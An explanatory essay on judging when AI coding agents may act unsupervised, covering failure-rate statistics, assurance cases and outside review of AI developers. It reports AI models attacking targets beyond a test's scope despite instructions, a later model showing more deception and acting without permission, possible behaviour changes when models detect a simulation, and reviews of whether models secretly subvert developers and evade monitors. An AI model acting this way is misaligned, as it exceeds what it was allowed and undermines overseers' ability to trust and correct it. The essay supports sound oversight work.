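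But a duty to report covers only what a company has found. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government systems. That may well be true, but no Australian agency can check it without access to the transcripts. According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Unless the law also requires companies to search, and lets someone else test how well they searched, a company that searches less carefully will have less to report.

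## How much evidence is enough to let an agent act?

Most of these legal duties matter after an agent has done harm. Before then, a company has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking, and how much evidence to require first. Whether the agent is trustworthy in general is too vague a basis for that decision, because the same agent might be harmless when it renames files in a trial copy and dangerous when it finds an access token with broad permissions on the live database.

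A usable statement of trust specifies the action, the version of the agent, the environment and the loss if something goes wrong. The mail-order company might decide that this version of the model and harness may rename files in the trial copy, because a wrong name would take only a few minutes to fix. That decision doesn't justify letting the agent delete customer records, or letting next month's version rename files.

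The unit of measurement also matters, because a failure rate that is low per tool call can be high per session. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a paper on how to show that critical software is reliable enough, lists several measures, including failures per hour, failures per demand and the chance of completing a whole mission. The sessions that Khan and K S studied averaged 457 tool calls each. If an agent failed once in 10,000 tool calls, about 4.5% of sessions that long would contain a failure.

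### Is reliable behaviour enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A good track record also seems to be enough evidence to let an agent act when its actions are frequent, low-stakes and easy to undo. If an agent has renamed 100,000 files correctly, for example, people probably don't need to know how it chooses the names.

A track record is evidence only about conditions like those in which the agent built it up. An engineer who knows which login column the deletion job reads could predict the harm from a new phone app that stores its logins elsewhere, but nobody could predict it from the job's clean record. Some actions are also too rare, or too harmful when they fail, for anyone to build up a record.

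A low failure rate also does not help the people affected by the remaining failures. Nian and colleagues argue that safety research in general reduces the probability of harm but leaves open whether anyone can reconstruct a harmful action and assign responsibility for it. Knowing that 99.99% of the agent's actions go well would not tell the 4,100 customers what went wrong in their case or who was responsible.

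Requiring an explanation of an agent's behaviour before letting it act would be too strict. Agents couldn't even rename files until researchers could reliably read a model's internal computation. Explanations can also be wrong, as with Claude Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Even a correct explanation doesn't establish how often the agent fails. The company may be certain that the old newsletter script misled the agent without knowing how many other scripts could do the same.

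A failure rate is evidence of how often an agent fails under the tested conditions. If a failure would cause little loss and the conditions will stay the same, that rate is enough to decide whether to let the agent act. The more the planned use differs from the tests, the more the decision has to rest on an explanation of the agent's behavior, which is evidence of whether the rate will still hold. Preferably, investigators will have tested that explanation by replay.

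### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has taken n actions without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far below 3/n, but if it were higher, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

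To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 actions without a failure. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would need 150 days to take that many. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, that agent would still fail once every 50 days on average.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 47,000 actions in total to support the same claim. It can't discard the failed series and start counting again, because at a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, one in twenty series of 30,000 actions will have no failures by luck, and a team that restarts after each failure will eventually get one. Restarting is legitimate only if the team has changed something, and then the earlier successes no longer count in the agent's favour either.

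Littlewood and Strigini ask the more practical question of how long the clean record will last. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees n clean actions, the chance that the next m are also clean is n/(n + m). (They work in hours of operation, but the formula also applies to actions.) After 30,000 clean actions, the chance of another 150 clean days is 50%, and the chance of a clean year, or 73,000 actions, is 29%.

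They were mainly concerned with much stricter requirements, such as the rule that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. That rule is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But to show by testing alone that a system has a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, someone would first have to run it without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

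Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve the problem. In test data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear first, and each later repair removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

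Other evidence, such as a proof or a developer's good record, helps, but Littlewood and Strigini find that the combination is not dramatically stronger than testing alone. Twenty years later, their *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* restates that every form of argument runs into limits as requirements become stricter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate such high reliability statistically.

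Few coding agents need to be as reliable as an aircraft. But their track records are much weaker evidence of reliability than the simple formula suggests, because the formula depends on several assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

### When a clean record misleads

The formula treats every action as an independent trial. Suppose the 30,000 actions came from 1,500 sessions of 20 actions each, and the agent's reading of the request decides whether all 20 succeed or all 20 fail. The company then has only 1,500 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The deletion job is an extreme case, since all 4,100 wrong deletions came from one misreading. A clean record can't show how strongly failures cluster, because it contains no failures. Without other evidence, the cautious choice is to count sessions, or even distinct types of request, instead of actions.

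The tested actions must also resemble the future ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. With agents, the mix of actions matters most. If 300 of the 30,000 clean actions were deletions and the rest were file edits, the bound for deletions alone is 3/300, or 1%. The record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave under attack, because an attacker who finds the one input in a million that makes it misbehave will use that input every time.

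The model is the part most likely to change. In September 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported simulations in which OpenAI models attacked targets outside the scope of a security test without being asked to. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A company with a long clean record from GPT-5.5 would have been wrong to assume that the record also applied to Astra.

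Finding no attacks by GPT-5.5 doesn't show that its true attack rate is zero. The other two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, then by the rule of three its true rate could be up to about 6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so the figures don't show how often the public version would attack anyone. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. It still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

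OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The two findings could both be correct because the tests covered different situations, so an overall score is not a good reason to assume that one version's record applies to the next. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI withheld it. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes press reports that it showed more deception than its predecessor and went ahead without permission. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports on a still later version, so even the 29.2% describes an older model.

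A history of harmless updates helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight updates that made nothing worse, the chance that the ninth will also be harmless is 90%.

The company can keep using a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it, and rerun the same set of tasks before switching. Khan and K S propose tying an agent's permissions to its results, with five levels that range from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for one class of task, and loses it automatically if an upgrade worsens its results. Before letting agents build on one another's work, they would require that independent checks back at least 95% of the items an agent marks as complete. In their own sessions, the figure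 was 42.2%. They present the targets as proposals, and no experiment yet shows that agents which meet them do less harm.

The last assumption is that someone notices every failure. If people notice only 80% of failures, each action has a chance of 0.8p of producing a visible one. The bound on the true rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(0.8n)

If people notice 80% of failures, 30,000 apparently clean actions put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.25 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If they notice only one failure in ten, the bound rises to 1 in 1,000, and if they notice none, the record is no evidence of safety. For the 1,500 independent sessions discussed earlier, with 80% of failures noticed, the bound is 1 in 400.

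The company has to estimate the 80%. It could plant 20 wrong deletions in a copy of the database and count how many its staff find. If they find 16, the estimate is 80%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Some failures surface only when a customer complains, so an action from last week shouldn't count as clean yet.

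Organisations that test models professionally have the same difficulty. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published capability results, though it acknowledges limits to what this can guarantee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a new monitor on replays of sessions in which a model had taken unwanted actions. The monitor caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. Replaying known failures is a sensible way to measure detection, but the result may be too favourable for kinds of failure nobody has seen.

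### Making failures cheaper

When the evidence falls short, the company can collect more or reduce the loss from a failure. Reducing the loss is often much easier. Suppose the company accepts an average loss from failures of ten cents per run. Dividing this by the loss from one failure gives the highest tolerable failure rate, and the rule of three gives the number of runs without a failure needed to show that the agent's rate is no higher. The $1.23 million in the second row is the loss in first-year sales from 4,100 customers.

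| Action | Loss from one failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file, with undo | $5 | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Delete any number of customers permanently | $1.23 million | 1 in 12.3 million | 37 million |
| Delete at most 50 customers permanently | $15,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Delete at most 50 customers, with 30 days to restore them | $200 in staff time | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |

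At 200 runs a day, the second row would take about 500 years. A cap and an undo period together cut the evidence needed by a factor of about 6,000. (Average loss is the wrong measure for a failure that would bankrupt the company, which calls for a stricter limit.)

The database or the service account should enforce the cap as a limited permission. The company can then check the configuration instead of estimating the model's reliability statistically, which is usually harder. The company should also check for ways around the limit, such as a stray token, given what happened at PocketOS.

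A nightly cap protects the company only if somebody reacts, because a faulty job that deletes 50 customers a night would still delete all 4,100 in 82 nights.

An undo period has a similar weakness, because someone has to notice the mistake before the period ends. A mistake affecting the customer who orders one hamper every Christmas would probably not be noticed in time. If one failure in ten goes unnoticed for 30 days, the average loss in the last row rises from $200 to $1,680, and the company needs about 50,000 clean runs instead of 6,000.

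Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, works well for code but is poor at undoing what the code has done. The company can restore last week's version of the deletion job in minutes, but this doesn't bring back the deleted records or recall an e-mail. To recover data, the company needs a backup that the agent can't reach and that someone has already tried restoring from.

Staged release limits the harm from failures while evidence accumulates. The deletion job could at first only list the customers it would delete, then delete a few a night, and run at full scale only if nothing went wrong. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026 with a model built for long tasks. While only a few people inside the company were using the model, staff saw failures that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures,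 and then restored limited access.

Each stage still tests the system only under that stage's conditions. A job that works for 50 customers may overload the database at 5,000, and a model that behaves well with trained staff may not behave well with the public. The company should therefore decide in advance what would make it go back a stage.

A job that runs once a night would need more than 16 years to complete even 6,000 clean runs. The company could instead check the accounts the job selects, since there are far more of them than nights.

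### An assurance case for the deletion job

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Suppose the company has repaired the deletion job so that telephone orders count as activity. A trial run lists 6,000 accounts for deletion. The company wants to support the claim that this version may delete up to 50 of them a night from the live database, with 30 days to restore any account deleted by mistake.

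| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of "inactive" is right | Customer service judged examples that included telephone and Christmas customers | Nobody may have thought of some other kind of customer, such as people who only receive gifts |
| The code follows the definition | Tests written by customer service, which also detected planted faults | A rare combination of dates or records may be untested |
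| The list is right | Customer service checked 300 randomly chosen accounts and found none that should stay | Up to 1% of the list could still be wrong, or 60 accounts, and more if the checkers missed any |
| The live program is the approved one | The digest on the server matches the attestation and the reviewed commit | Someone may have compromised the build platform |
| A mistake is reversible | Staff restored 20 deleted accounts in a trial | Up to about 14% of restorations could fail, and some customers will notice too late |
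| Someone will notice if conditions change | An alert for any deleted customer who contacts the company, tested with a planted case | The alert may stop working, or a new app may store activity elsewhere |

The third row applies the rule of three to accounts instead of nights, so a few days of checking gives a useful bound. The company can also fall back on this bound if the reasoning in the first two rows is wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) argues that regulators are right to value such "backup claims", even though they would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

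A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the definition and the tests make the company 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 10,000 deletions will be wrong. If it knows nothing about the other 5% of cases, it has to allow for every deletion being wrong in them, and the overall bound is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. If the sample shows that at most 1 in 100 would be wrong even then, the bound becomes

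0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000. The weak backup claim improves the overall bound more than eightyfold, whereas perfecting the main claim without raising confidence in it would hardly have changed the result. (The calculation takes the 1% at face value, although the sample supports it only with 95% confidence.)

The doubts in the table are not independent. If customer service forgets people who only receive gifts, the examples and tests will omit them, and the same staff may miss them again when they check the list. Multiplying the small doubts together as if they were independent would make the case look much stronger than it is. Someone outside customer service, such as the accounts department or the customers, would provide a better test of the first row.

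The company still has to decide whether to accept the risk that the case describes. If it deleted 60 accounts by mistake and none of those customers came back, it would lose $18,000 in first-year sales. For perhaps $6,000, it could write to all 6,000 people a month before deleting their accounts. That would probably be a better use of money than another round of tests, since the customers know best whether they still want an account.

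If replays have confirmed the explanation that the newsletter script caused the misreading, the company has reason to believe the repair removed the cause, and it can look for other jobs that use the same definition. But the case covers only this version of a program that does the same thing every night with the same data, so it gives the company no reason to let the agent write the next deletion job unsupervised.

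### Safety cases for AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case, an assurance case about safety, to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers in those industries begin the case when they start developing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not count companies that build products on these models as developers. Even a perfect safety case from a supplier would therefore not cover the mail-order company's deletion job, so the company would have to write its own. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, with lists of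 common types of claim, argument and evidence. These could save a small company a lot of work, though people may fill in every box without asking whether the argument holds.

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its release. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. The post says that an advisory group "may" review the decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which doesn't commit the company to a review of every decision. thezvi doubted that an earlier OpenAI proposal for safety cases in training would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be a great improvement.

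Safety cases have serious weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that most attempts to show very high reliability combined different kinds of evidence in an informal and often unconvincing way. Writing the argument down shows how the evidence is combined, but doesn't supply the missing numbers. The person writing the case usually wants approval, and so has a reason to look for favourable evidence. The case can address only failures that someone has imagined. AISI, whose own tests drew on earlier incidents, calls spotting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question, Help Net Security reports.

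These objections show that nobody should accept a case just because it exists, but they are less persuasive as reasons to do without one. A company that lets an agent act without writing down its reasons for doing so has the same gaps in its evidence, and outsiders can't find them.

### Letting outsiders check the case

An outside reviewer can look for what the author left out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an early example of such a review. In November 2026, OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

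| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI links the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments.

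Apollo's assignment resembles a small assurance case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months on four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The value of the third claim depends on the fourth, because if monitors would notice only a tenth of attempts, a year with no reported attempts would be weak evidence that none took place.

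Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are better than publishing nothing, but OpenAI still controls part of the evidence in a review of itself.

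Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. The criticism seems fair, because OpenAI grants assessors only the access it thinks each assessment needs, and they may not know what else to ask for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Common standards could make such reviews easier to compare, but a body founded by the companies it sets standards for would raise the same question of independence.
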